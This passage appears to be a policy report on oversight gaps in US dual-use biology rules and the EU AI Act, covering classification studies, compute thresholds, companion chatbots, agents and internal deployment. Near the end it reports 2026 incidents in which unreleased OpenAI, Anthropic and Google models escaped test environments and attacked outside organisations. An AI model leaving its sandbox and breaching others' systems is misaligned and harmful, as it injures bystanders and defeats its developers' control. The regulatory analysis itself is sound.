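For each project, participants read four to eight pages of background and answered questions adapted from the government's 2014 guide to assessing DURC. They then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5 and considered eight ways of managing it, from extra training to stopping the project. Between 8 and 11 experts and 27 to 30 students assessed each project.

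The experts' ratings spanned four of the five points on the scale for two of the projects. A single unusual rating can produce a range that wide, but other results also suggest real disagreement. The researchers found no evidence that the experts' ratings varied less than the students'. The experts' estimates of the share of all synthetic biology research with the potential to be DURC ranged from 3 to 100 per cent.

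Experts did rate the projects less risky on average, at 2.3 compared with the students' 2.9. The largest gap was over psilocybin, which experts rated 1.8 and students 3.5. The researchers suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. If so, a sentence in the instructions settling that question could have removed much of the gap.

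The experts also disagreed about what to do. Two experts picked at random gave the same answer on about 60 per cent of the possible measures for a project. They agreed 81 per cent of the time about whether to modify or stop the project, mostly because few experts wanted to do either. On the other six measures they agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected if both had tossed coins.

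Such differences could affect a committee's decision. Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project wanted to stop it. If the same proportion of other experts would want to stop it, a randomly chosen committee of five has a 24 per cent chance of including none of them. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is 51 per cent. If two such committees reviewed the same project, only one of them would have a member who wanted to stop it about 36 per cent of the time for the insect project and half the time for psilocybin. Members who want to stop a project might not persuade the others, but without them a committee may never discuss stopping it.

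The government's questions did not seem to help much. Students rated each project before and after answering them, and their average ratings barely changed. The researchers did not run this comparison with the experts, and an average can stay the same while individual ratings rise and fall. But the result suggests that general questions about harm and likelihood may not be enough to make reviewers agree.

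Several features of the study may exaggerate the disagreement. Participants worked alone, whereas a real committee can pool its knowledge and ask the project team for details. The competition bans the most dangerous work, and the researchers chose projects that raised some concern, so the sample had few easy cases. Experts might agree quickly about the flu project described above. On the other hand, the researchers combined the four possible answers about each measure into two, which may have hidden some disagreement. The sample was also small, and all the experts came from the United States, Canada or Europe.

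The data are from 2021, so they cannot show how reviewers apply the 2026 definition. But the participants had a similar task, which was to judge how badly a project's results might harm society and how likely that harm was. Under the old lists, every institution could have excused all four projects from mandatory review, which would have been consistent but possibly wrong. Under a definition based on outcomes, someone has to judge such projects, and the study suggests that the judgment may depend on who makes it. The new policy therefore seems likely to reduce scope exclusion but increase inconsistent classification.

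The single national body should limit this problem for the projects it sees, because institutions will no longer apply separate standards at that stage. But it will see a project only if the researcher, the institution or the funder first recognises it as a potential case. Agencies could reduce disagreement at that earlier stage by publishing worked examples and stating clearly what is out of scope. The Stanford and iGEM researchers also recommend that each committee member form a view privately and share it before discussion starts, so that confident or senior members have less influence over the rest.

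### Reactions and deadlines

Lipsitch made a similar point about the policy itself. He thought the ways agencies could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as Reardon (2026) reported for *Science* in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believed its purpose was "to put a chill" on infectious disease research. The policy's text does not establish that motive, but vague wording could discourage researchers even without it. Gronvall also objects, in Huxiu's translation, that scientists cannot always predict what an experiment will produce. The 2017 framework had the same problem.

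The penalties may further discourage research. A researcher who fails to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research can lose federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Reporting harmless work as potentially dangerous carries no similar penalty, but the researcher must then prepare a full assessment and wait for a review that is supposed to take up to 90 days. Researchers can avoid both the penalty and the delay by choosing another subject. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told *Science*, which Huxiu cites, that he feared broad reporting duties and harsh penalties would drive scientists away from valuable work. ASM (2026) criticised the policy's categories as broadly defined and warned that shutting down the research in them would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

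In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Segal called the policy a step towards ensuring that other countries meet American standards, but he would rather the United States invested in safer facilities and training than risked prohibiting useful research. The policy addresses part of this criticism by stating that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or countermeasures. That assurance is less helpful to scientists doing basic research, who may not know whether their work will lead to a treatment.

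NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the policy in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit government-wide ban on DGOF research. He also argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be assessing their own work. This is an improvement on the 2017 framework, whose review group belonged to the same department as the funder. But agencies still have to spot cases that researchers have missed, and the new body can only make recommendations to the agencies.

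Many of the disputed terms could become clearer once agencies explain how they will apply them. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the national review body and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. Counted from the policy's date, the deadlines were October 18 and November 17, 2026. Huxiu's translation instead gives October 26 for the review body, which is 90 days after the policy's release. Another passage in the policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, for implementation guidance. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether agencies have met either of the earlier deadlines.

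The delay matters most to researchers whose projects NIH has already stopped. NIH stated in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it would process the flagged projects only after agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body. If either is late, some tuberculosis researchers will have waited more than 16 months for a decision on whether their work was dangerous.

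## How does the EU AI Act sort systems, and can people apply it?

Unlike the tuberculosis researchers, who have to wait for officials to classify their work, a company that sells artificial intelligence in the European Union normally classifies its own product before putting it on the market. The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are classified as such because of their intended use or the product they belong to. If the company concludes that its system is high-risk, it must meet requirements for training data, technical documentation, human oversight and quality management. If it concludes otherwise, it avoids almost all of this work.

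The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. (General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.) The levels overlap because "limited risk" refers to duties to be open about the use of AI, which high-risk systems can also have. A company therefore has to check several articles of the Act to find all its duties.

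### From scope to transparency

A company that plans to sell software that handles job applications first has to establish whether the Act applies. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 2 covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, but excludes some uses, such as military ones.

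The software must also meet the Act's definition of AI. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the definition into a question for companies, which includes whether the system infers its responses or follows only fixed rules. A program that rejects every applicant without a degree would probably fall outside the definition, and therefore outside the Act's scope, even if the degree had nothing to do with the job.

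Article 5 prohibits some practices. The European Commission's guide lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Software that reads employees' emotions from their faces would normally be illegal. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, classifies it as high-risk instead if it serves medical or safety purposes.

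In July 2026, lawmakers added a ninth prohibition, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes, if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban just by advertising a different purpose.

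The company next considers Article 6(1), which covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The AI is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the product. Recruitment software is neither, so Article 6(1) does not apply.

For other companies this step can be difficult, and the EU changed it in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, says that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts a surgical robot's display for the surgeon's comfort would presumably be excluded, unless a blank screen during an operation could hurt the patient.

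Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. These fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within these areas, only the listed uses are high-risk. In recruitment, they include targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

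A system with a listed use can still leave the high-risk tier under Article 6(3), if its intended role is one of these:

- to perform a narrow procedural task
- to improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- to prepare for an assessment

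The European Commission's draft says these conditions are exhaustive and that there is no separate test of whether the system poses a significant risk. A system that meets one of the conditions may leave the tier "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". The provider has to describe what the system does, but does not have to estimate how likely it is to harm anyone. Exemptions under the Common Rule work similarly.

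The exceptions do not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability or performance at work. A tool that uses anonymised data to audit past hiring decisions can qualify for an exception. If it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions, it is profiling them and remains high-risk.

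Article 50 sets transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people, generate synthetic content, recognise emotions or categorise people by biometric data. If the recruitment software chats with applicants, the company must make sure they know they are talking to a machine, whichever tier the software is in.

### One recruitment tool in two tiers

The company could build its software to rank applicants or only to put the information from their CVs into a standard format. The table shows how the result changes.

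| Step | Software that ranks applicants | Software that organises CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covered, if it meets the definition of AI | Covered, if it meets the definition of AI |
| Prohibited practices | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Safety component | No | No |
| Listed use | Yes: recruitment | Yes: recruitment |
| Exception under Article 6(3) | None, because it evaluates candidates and influences who is chosen | Narrow procedural task |
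| Transparency duties | Only if it has a function that Article 50 covers | Only if it has a function that Article 50 covers |
| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system |

Both columns follow examples in the European Commission's draft. In the first column, the software compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a score for each candidate or a list of the top five. The recruiters may overrule it, but the software is still high-risk because they rely on its rankings. The company cannot lower the software's tier by requiring a person to approve every decision, since that would not change its purpose.

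In the second example, the software recognises the information in CVs and stores it in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission's officials thought this had no material effect on who got the job. They called it a narrow procedural task but mistakenly cited the paragraph for preparatory tasks, which suggests the exceptions are easy to confuse. The draft accepts elsewhere that both exceptions can apply to the same system.

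The difference between the tiers can be small. In another of the draft's examples, a high-risk tool searches websites and a recruitment agency's own CV database for people who match criteria such as years of experience, then produces a shortlist. But a recruiter who searches the supposedly low-risk database for engineers with five years' experience may get something very like a shortlist. The examples do not make clear how much the company's search function could do before the software became high-risk.

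The same problem arises with software that writes job descriptions. It can qualify for an exception if a recruiter supplies the required skills and qualifications, but not if the software chooses them. This distinction makes sense, because an unnecessary requirement can exclude good candidates. But a provider whose routine update lets the software choose requirements could move its product into the high-risk tier without noticing.

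Companies also cannot avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a product into parts. If the software that organises CVs feeds its results into the ranking software, and together they influence who is hired, the draft treats them as one high-risk system. It applies the same reasoning to groups of AI agents that work together towards a listed use.

A system's classification can also depend on who uses it. An employment agency's system is high-risk if it recommends vacancies to jobseekers. A system that jobseekers use to rank vacancies for themselves is outside the listed use, because no employer or agency controls it. Yet either system could steer women towards worse-paid jobs. The draft's distinction reflects the power employers and agencies have over applicants, but it poorly predicts whether the recommendations are fair.

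### Can companies classify their own systems?

An early attempt to apply the rules to a large number of systems left 40 per cent of them unclassified. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 systems under the draft law. The systems came from a public library of examples and covered ten business functions, including marketing, purchasing and human resources. appliedAI considered 19 of them high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, and could not classify the other 42. Depending on how many of those 42 are high-risk, the high-risk share of all the systems would be between 18 and 58 per cent. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent.

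The doubts varied a lot by function. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. One source of doubt was whether a company is acting on behalf of the police when the law requires it to look for fraud or money laundering. Another was what counted as a safety component. For example, software that predicts when a machine will need repairs may not be part of the machine.

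These figures do not show how often companies would misclassify their own systems. The study relied on published descriptions, and a company would know much more about its own product. The study also predates the final law, including the present wording of Article 6(3). In discussions with appliedAI, European institutions suggested that most of the unclear cases could belong in the lower tier. If so, the share of high-risk systems in the sample was closer to 18 per cent than to 58 per cent.

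Schnitzer and colleagues tested the final law on practitioners at one international company with more than 100,000 employees. They built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act and offered definitions, examples and the contact details of an expert. In the first round, 11 employees each used it to classify a real AI project while at least two researchers watched. The projects included software that looked for fights in live video from trains and a chatbot that answered questions about cybersecurity.

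Ten of the 11 answered a follow-up survey, and half of those who gave an opinion, at most five people, felt confident using the questionnaire without help. The researchers sometimes explained a question when asked, which may have made these people more confident than they would have been alone.

In the second round, 67 employees used the questionnaire on their own, and 21 (31 per cent) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about Annex I, which required them to know whether any of about 20 product laws applied to their system and whether that law required an independent assessment. Each law has its own definitions and procedures, which makes the question hard to answer. Few employees looked for help from a person, with only 9 per cent opening the expert's contact details.

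Both rounds measured how difficult people found the questions, not whether they chose the right tier. Schnitzer and colleagues describe how someone could find the questions easy and still choose the wrong tier. The Act's definition of a safety component differed from the one in the EU's machinery law, so an engineer who knew that law well could apply the wrong definition without realising it. Other people may have struggled but chosen correctly, so the share who made a mistake could be higher or lower than the 31 per cent who reported difficulty.

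In the observed sessions, several participants answered the question about prohibited practices by considering how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was intended to do, so they often misclassified it. This mistake would tend to place too many systems in the prohibited category. It is understandable, because Article 5 describes harmful actions and results, while much of Article 6 concerns a system's purpose. Participants with a clearly defined product found the questions easier than those whose product had many functions or was still in development.

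*Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (Hanif, 2023) measured how accurately people classify AI systems, but only under the draft law. Sixteen people, some with legal training, first used the text of the law and then a decision tree, a series of questions leading to a tier. With the tree, they were slightly faster and more accurate, and they agreed with each other slightly more. Since everyone used the tree second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

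Hanif measured accuracy only for systems whose tier was obvious. For borderline systems, the study measured agreement and speed, presumably because there was no accepted answer to compare with. Lawyers agreed with one another more than other participants did and worked faster, but both groups found the borderline systems hard. A decision tree can ensure that people consider the right questions in the right order, but it cannot be used to determine whether a search function "materially influences" a hiring decision if the law is unclear.

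### Does the high-risk tier cover too much or too little?

Companies that are unsure about the law may treat harmless systems as high-risk. appliedAI expected most of them to do this as a precaution, and had already heard from software vendors that customers were avoiding AI that might turn out to be high-risk. It also cited a survey of 113 AI start-ups and 15 investment firms, many of which considered the requirements for data and risk management difficult or very difficult. On this view, vague categories will lead some companies not to build or buy even systems that belong in the lower tier.

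The override for profiling may also catch trivial cases. Suppose a program ranks applicants for a weekend café job by their customer service experience. It evaluates people using their personal data, so no exception applies, although a rejected applicant could easily try another café. Its provider would have the same main duties as the provider of software that ranks applicants for permanent jobs at a large employer.

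European lawmakers partly accepted the complaint that the high-risk tier included too many systems. In their amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the old definition of a safety component risked making more systems high-risk than was justified, and they narrowed it. But appliedAI counted only the systems the rules might cover, and nobody measured how dangerous those systems were, so neither the count nor the lawmakers' explanation shows how many harmless systems the tier contains. Most of the human resources systems may well deserve close scrutiny, because a biased program can reject thousands of people before anyone notices.

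There is also a good argument that Article 6(3) exempts too many systems. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for an exception, and qualifying saves it a great deal of work. It has to show only that the system's task fits one of the four descriptions, not that the system is safe. For example, if the software that organises CVs fails to recognise foreign degrees, recruiters who search the database for graduates will never find applicants who studied abroad. The software keeps those applicants from being considered even though it doesn't score or reject anyone.

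The European Commission's draft offers some protection against this, because the Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. A provider that uses an exception must also record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the record and overrule the provider. The July amendments reduced the information providers must enter but kept the duty to register. Researchers should eventually be able to see from the database how often companies use the exceptions and for what kinds of system.

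A provider that decides its system has no listed use does not need an exception, so it has nothing to register and the system will not appear in the database. A company that wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to claim that its software helps recruiters with administration and is not intended for recruitment. If many companies do this, the database will make self-classification look more reliable than it is.

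*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to European leaders that raises a similar objection to the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations. The argument applies at least as strongly to recruitment software, because many more companies can make it.

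### What the draft guidelines settle

The May 2026 draft resolves several doubts that appliedAI found. A private company that is legally required to look for money laundering is acting for itself, so its software is not a law enforcement system. The employment rules cover employees and many self-employed people, including those who find work through online platforms. Software that assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits is high-risk, but software that considers only objective factors such as availability is not.

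A clear rule may still put a system in the wrong tier. The draft treats software that assesses an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, but excludes the assessment of a business owner who personally backs a loan to their company, because the company is the main beneficiary. This exclusion makes the rule easier to apply, but the owner may lose their livelihood if the software wrongly advises against the loan, much as an employee might be harmed by being refused a mortgage.

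Other questions remain open. A company has to judge whether a tool "appreciably influences" the hiring process to decide if it evaluates candidates, and whether a component is "genuinely separable" from a high-risk system to decide if it can have its own exception. The long list of examples will help companies whose products resemble one of them, but the companies most likely to create a novel harm are those with more unusual products, and they will still have to interpret the general wording.

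The guidelines do not appear to be final. The Commission marked the May version as a draft for consultation, and Uuk's November 24 round-up did not mention a final one. The draft also predates the July amendments, so any guidance based on the old definition of a safety component will need revision.

### When the duties apply

Companies have more time to classify their systems than the original law gave them. The table combines dates from the Commission's guide and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

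| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; a transparency duty for some content generators already on the market |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III |
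| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I |

The duties for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, were due to start in August 2026 but will now start 16 months later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary of the amendments, describes this postponement as significant. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's summary, points out that the general start date for the transparency duties in Article 50 did not move. A company that sells recruitment software with a chatbot must therefore already consider Article 50, even though the high-risk duties will not apply to its candidate rankings for another year.

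The delay was partly due to missing technical standards, which are meant to give companies a recognised way to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The high-risk duties have not started, so participants in all the studies of classification had little to lose by choosing the stricter tier. A participant in Schnitzer and colleagues' study could call a project high-risk without paying for the documentation and checks that would follow. From December 2027, a provider of recruitment software will have to pay for them, which will give it a stronger reason to decide that its product only organises CVs and so is not high-risk.

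## Which AI harms fall outside the Act's tiers?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted systems by intended purpose, assuming that providers would know what their products were for. A company that sells recruitment software does know, even if it disagrees with the authorities about the risk tier. But the proposal had no proper place for a model that can draft a job advertisement, summarise a medical paper and write software. The developer of such a model could truthfully say that it had no listed use in mind.

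### How general-purpose models were added

European governments had begun to discuss this gap before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it obvious. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, proposed applying some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 put duties on the developers of the underlying models instead. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct rather than binding rules, because they feared for European AI companies. The December 2023 compromise created two classes of general-purpose model, separate from the tiers for AI systems.

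Most providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, and all must publish a summary of their training data. If a model's capabilities or reach could lead to large-scale harm, the Act treats it as having systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

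The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. WilmerHale (2025), a law firm, explains that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model meets this threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

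### The computation threshold

The computation used to train a model is a proxy for what the model can do, which is harder to measure. Engineers estimate this computation by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data, and then by 6. They use 6 because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model.

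Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above it. At 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

The table applies the formula to four models, using their developers' published sizes. The two Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, use only a small part of their parameters for any one token, and only that part enters the formula.

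| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta, December 2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |

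Meta said Llama 3.3 approached the performance of its much larger predecessor in some applications. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Kimi K2 was among the strongest downloadable models of its time, and its training used less than a third of the threshold amount of compute. The presumption therefore applies to the largest Llama 3.1 but not to newer models that match or beat it at many tasks.

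Developers can get more capability from the same training computation in several ways. One is distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. Under the Act's recitals, the computation used to generate those answers counts toward the small model's total, but the computation another company used to train the larger model presumably does not. Developers can also let a model reason for longer on each question. A 70-billion-parameter model performs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so reasoning through 10,000 tokens instead of answering in 100 takes a hundred times as much computation, none of which is added to the training total.

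Training also becomes more efficient as developers improve their data and methods. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every year. A model that took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could then be matched in 2026 by one that took 9.5 × 10^24, just under the Act's threshold. If the threshold stayed fixed, it would miss increasingly capable models each year while still imposing the stricter duties on older, less capable ones.

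Defenders of the threshold reply that it is only a first filter. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, and regulators can check the estimate against records of the hardware used. Test scores would be closer to the real concern, but they can be unstable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Tests of skill may be more stable than tests of refusal. Developers who want the most capable model also tend to use a great deal of computation still, so the threshold should catch most frontier models.

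This is a good defence of using computation to decide which models to examine first. It is a less convincing defence of the Act, because a provider whose model falls below the threshold has no duty to examine it for systemic risk unless the Commission steps in. A risky model that the threshold misses may therefore never be examined.

### Companion chatbots

Even a perfect threshold would classify only models, and many harms depend on the product a company builds from one. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, are an example. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his suicide. None of the eight areas in Annex III covers companionship, so these chatbots are not normally high-risk.

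Providers must disclose that an AI companion is a machine, and *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024) gives chatbots as a standard example of the limited-risk tier. The disclosure duty protects people from deception, but dependence is a different harm, because a lonely teenager may know that a companion is software and still become dependent on it.

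Some AI companions might be illegal. Fry lists prohibitions on manipulative techniques and on exploiting people's age, disability or social circumstances, where these cause "significant harm". These prohibitions could well cover a chatbot designed to make children feel guilty for logging off. They would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that is simply warm, agreeable and available all night, although a vulnerable user might suffer the same harm. A regulator has few options for such a chatbot between banning it and requiring a notice. The Act's high-risk duties, such as managing risks before release and monitoring the product afterwards, would suit this case, but they apply only to listed uses.

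The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use and defines it as inferring feelings from biometric data. An AI companion that judges a user's mood from their voice may therefore be high-risk, while one that infers the same mood from typed messages is not. This difference has little to do with how dependent the user might become.

Gasiola and colleagues describe minimal risk as a residual category, which contains every system that the other levels leave out. The Act treats the risks of these systems as acceptable. That judgement is probably sound for a spam filter, but nobody made it about kinds of product that hardly existed when the Commission drew up its list.

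Adding companion chatbots to Annex III would create new errors, because the same product can be harmless for someone practising French and dangerous for someone with delusions. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society groups about the Act in 15 sessions and held a workshop with 15 participants. Several of those consulted questioned fixed risk categories, arguing that many harms depend on context. Companies generally supported the risk-based approach, so the criticism was more about where to set the boundaries between categories than about abolishing them.

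### AI agents

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks such as sending emails, editing files or making payments. The damage it can do depends mostly on its permissions. Suppose the owner of a small shop gives an agent access to the shop's accounts, and it deletes the customer records. The Act doesn't list managing a shop as a high-risk use, so the agent's provider had none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even if the accident was predictable.

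If the shopkeeper then asks the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent is being used for something the Act lists as high-risk. A business that changes a system's purpose like this can take on a provider's duties under the Act, although the shopkeeper knows far less about the agent than the company that built it. An agent can change tiers with each instruction a user types, and nobody reclassifies a product that often.

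The rules for general-purpose models fill part of this gap. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including a possible loss of control. This requirement should lead providers to consider whether an agent could evade human supervision. It is less likely to help the shopkeeper, because one lost set of records is not a systemic harm, and a provider could overlook thousands of small losses if nobody adds them up.

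### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use their best models internally before selling them, and may never sell some. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Kwon and Casper explain that this period matters because staff may use versions that comply with any request, and may give a model powers that a customer's chatbot usually lacks, such as changing code, starting training runs or directing other AI systems.

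The Act does not explicitly state whether it covers a provider's internal use of its own model. It applies to systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo, like Kwon and Casper, argues that internal use can still be covered through recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act. Under the recital, a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff usually can't do much with a model until it is built into a system with tools and access to company data, so on this reading the Act would cover most serious internal use.

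This reading is plausible, but a company could dispute it. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Recital 97 also excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that staff use only in California is also hard to describe as in use "in the Union". Pistillo answers that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, which might include research results sent to a European office.

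Covering models that a company uses only internally would not, by itself, tell regulators much about them. Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed capability reports promised under the EU's code of practice are due when a company puts a model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. The company also judges when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. If engineers retrain it slightly every day and give it another tool every week, they could treat each change as trivial and never reassess the model.

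California's 2025 frontier AI law addresses internal use more directly than the Act does. It requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company must also review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but Kwon and Casper found no definition of that word.

### The agents that left their tests

In 2026 several companies found that models could harm outsiders before release. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Soares reports that in September Google described an incident in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

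These events match none of the listed uses, such as hiring staff or running a power station, because the companies were testing the models. If the Act applies, it does so through the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, where the status of the model matters. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

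The Commission has acted as though the Act does apply. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers on August 2. According to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot leave.

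By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg article cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds that a company violated the Act, it can impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of the company's yearly sales.

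### Does the research exemption apply?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers quoted in the October coverage doubted that it does. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Both exclusions appear to apply to an unreleased model that escaped while a company was still testing it.

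The Commission answered in its statement to Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This would make little sense if all testing were exempt, since a provider has to do much of that assessment before release. But Pistillo separates when duties apply to a covered model from which models are covered, and the Commission's statement addresses only the timing. It is a strong argument about a model that the company later sold, but a weaker one about a model that it never intended to sell.

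Whether the testing exemption covers an unsold model depends largely on how staff were using it. If engineers already relied on it for daily programming, the company had arguably put it into service, which would have ended the exemption for earlier testing. The company has a better case for the exemption if the model ran only in experiments. OpenAI's description of its model as a research model does not establish that the exemption applies, because a company can use a research model for ordinary work.

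A company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this exemption narrowly, as excluding research that improves a company's products. He draws an analogy to the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research partly by its small scale (under one tonne of a substance a year) and by controlled conditions that limit people's exposure. By that analogy, deliberately training a small model to misbehave in order to study it would count as scientific research, but finding a cheaper way to train the next commercial model would not.

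The chemical comparison counts against the companies, because a test was not well controlled if the model reached other people's computers. But it is only an analogy, and Pistillo himself observes that some pure science is enormous, such as research at the Large Hadron Collider, and that the EU's privacy law does not define research by scale. A court might also ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions, rather than assume from the model's escape that it had not.

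Exempting testing makes sense as long as the experiment stays inside the laboratory. Developers have to find out whether a model can hack before they release it, and heavy duties on every experiment could discourage them from looking. But once an experiment damages someone else's systems, the people harmed are bystanders, like the Linux developers who spent their time on deliberately flawed patches, and it does not help them that the model was not for sale.

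The law researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", built on ideas such as placing something on the market. Kwon and Casper attribute the gaps over internal use to the same assumption, that risk begins only after development ends. They contrast this with medicines, whose makers must submit trial plans to US regulators before testing, and nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site.

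The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, but these remedies achieve little if customers never had the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned Soares that a provider could also announce that it had shut down the model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators specify what they might require instead, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the provider fixes the problem.

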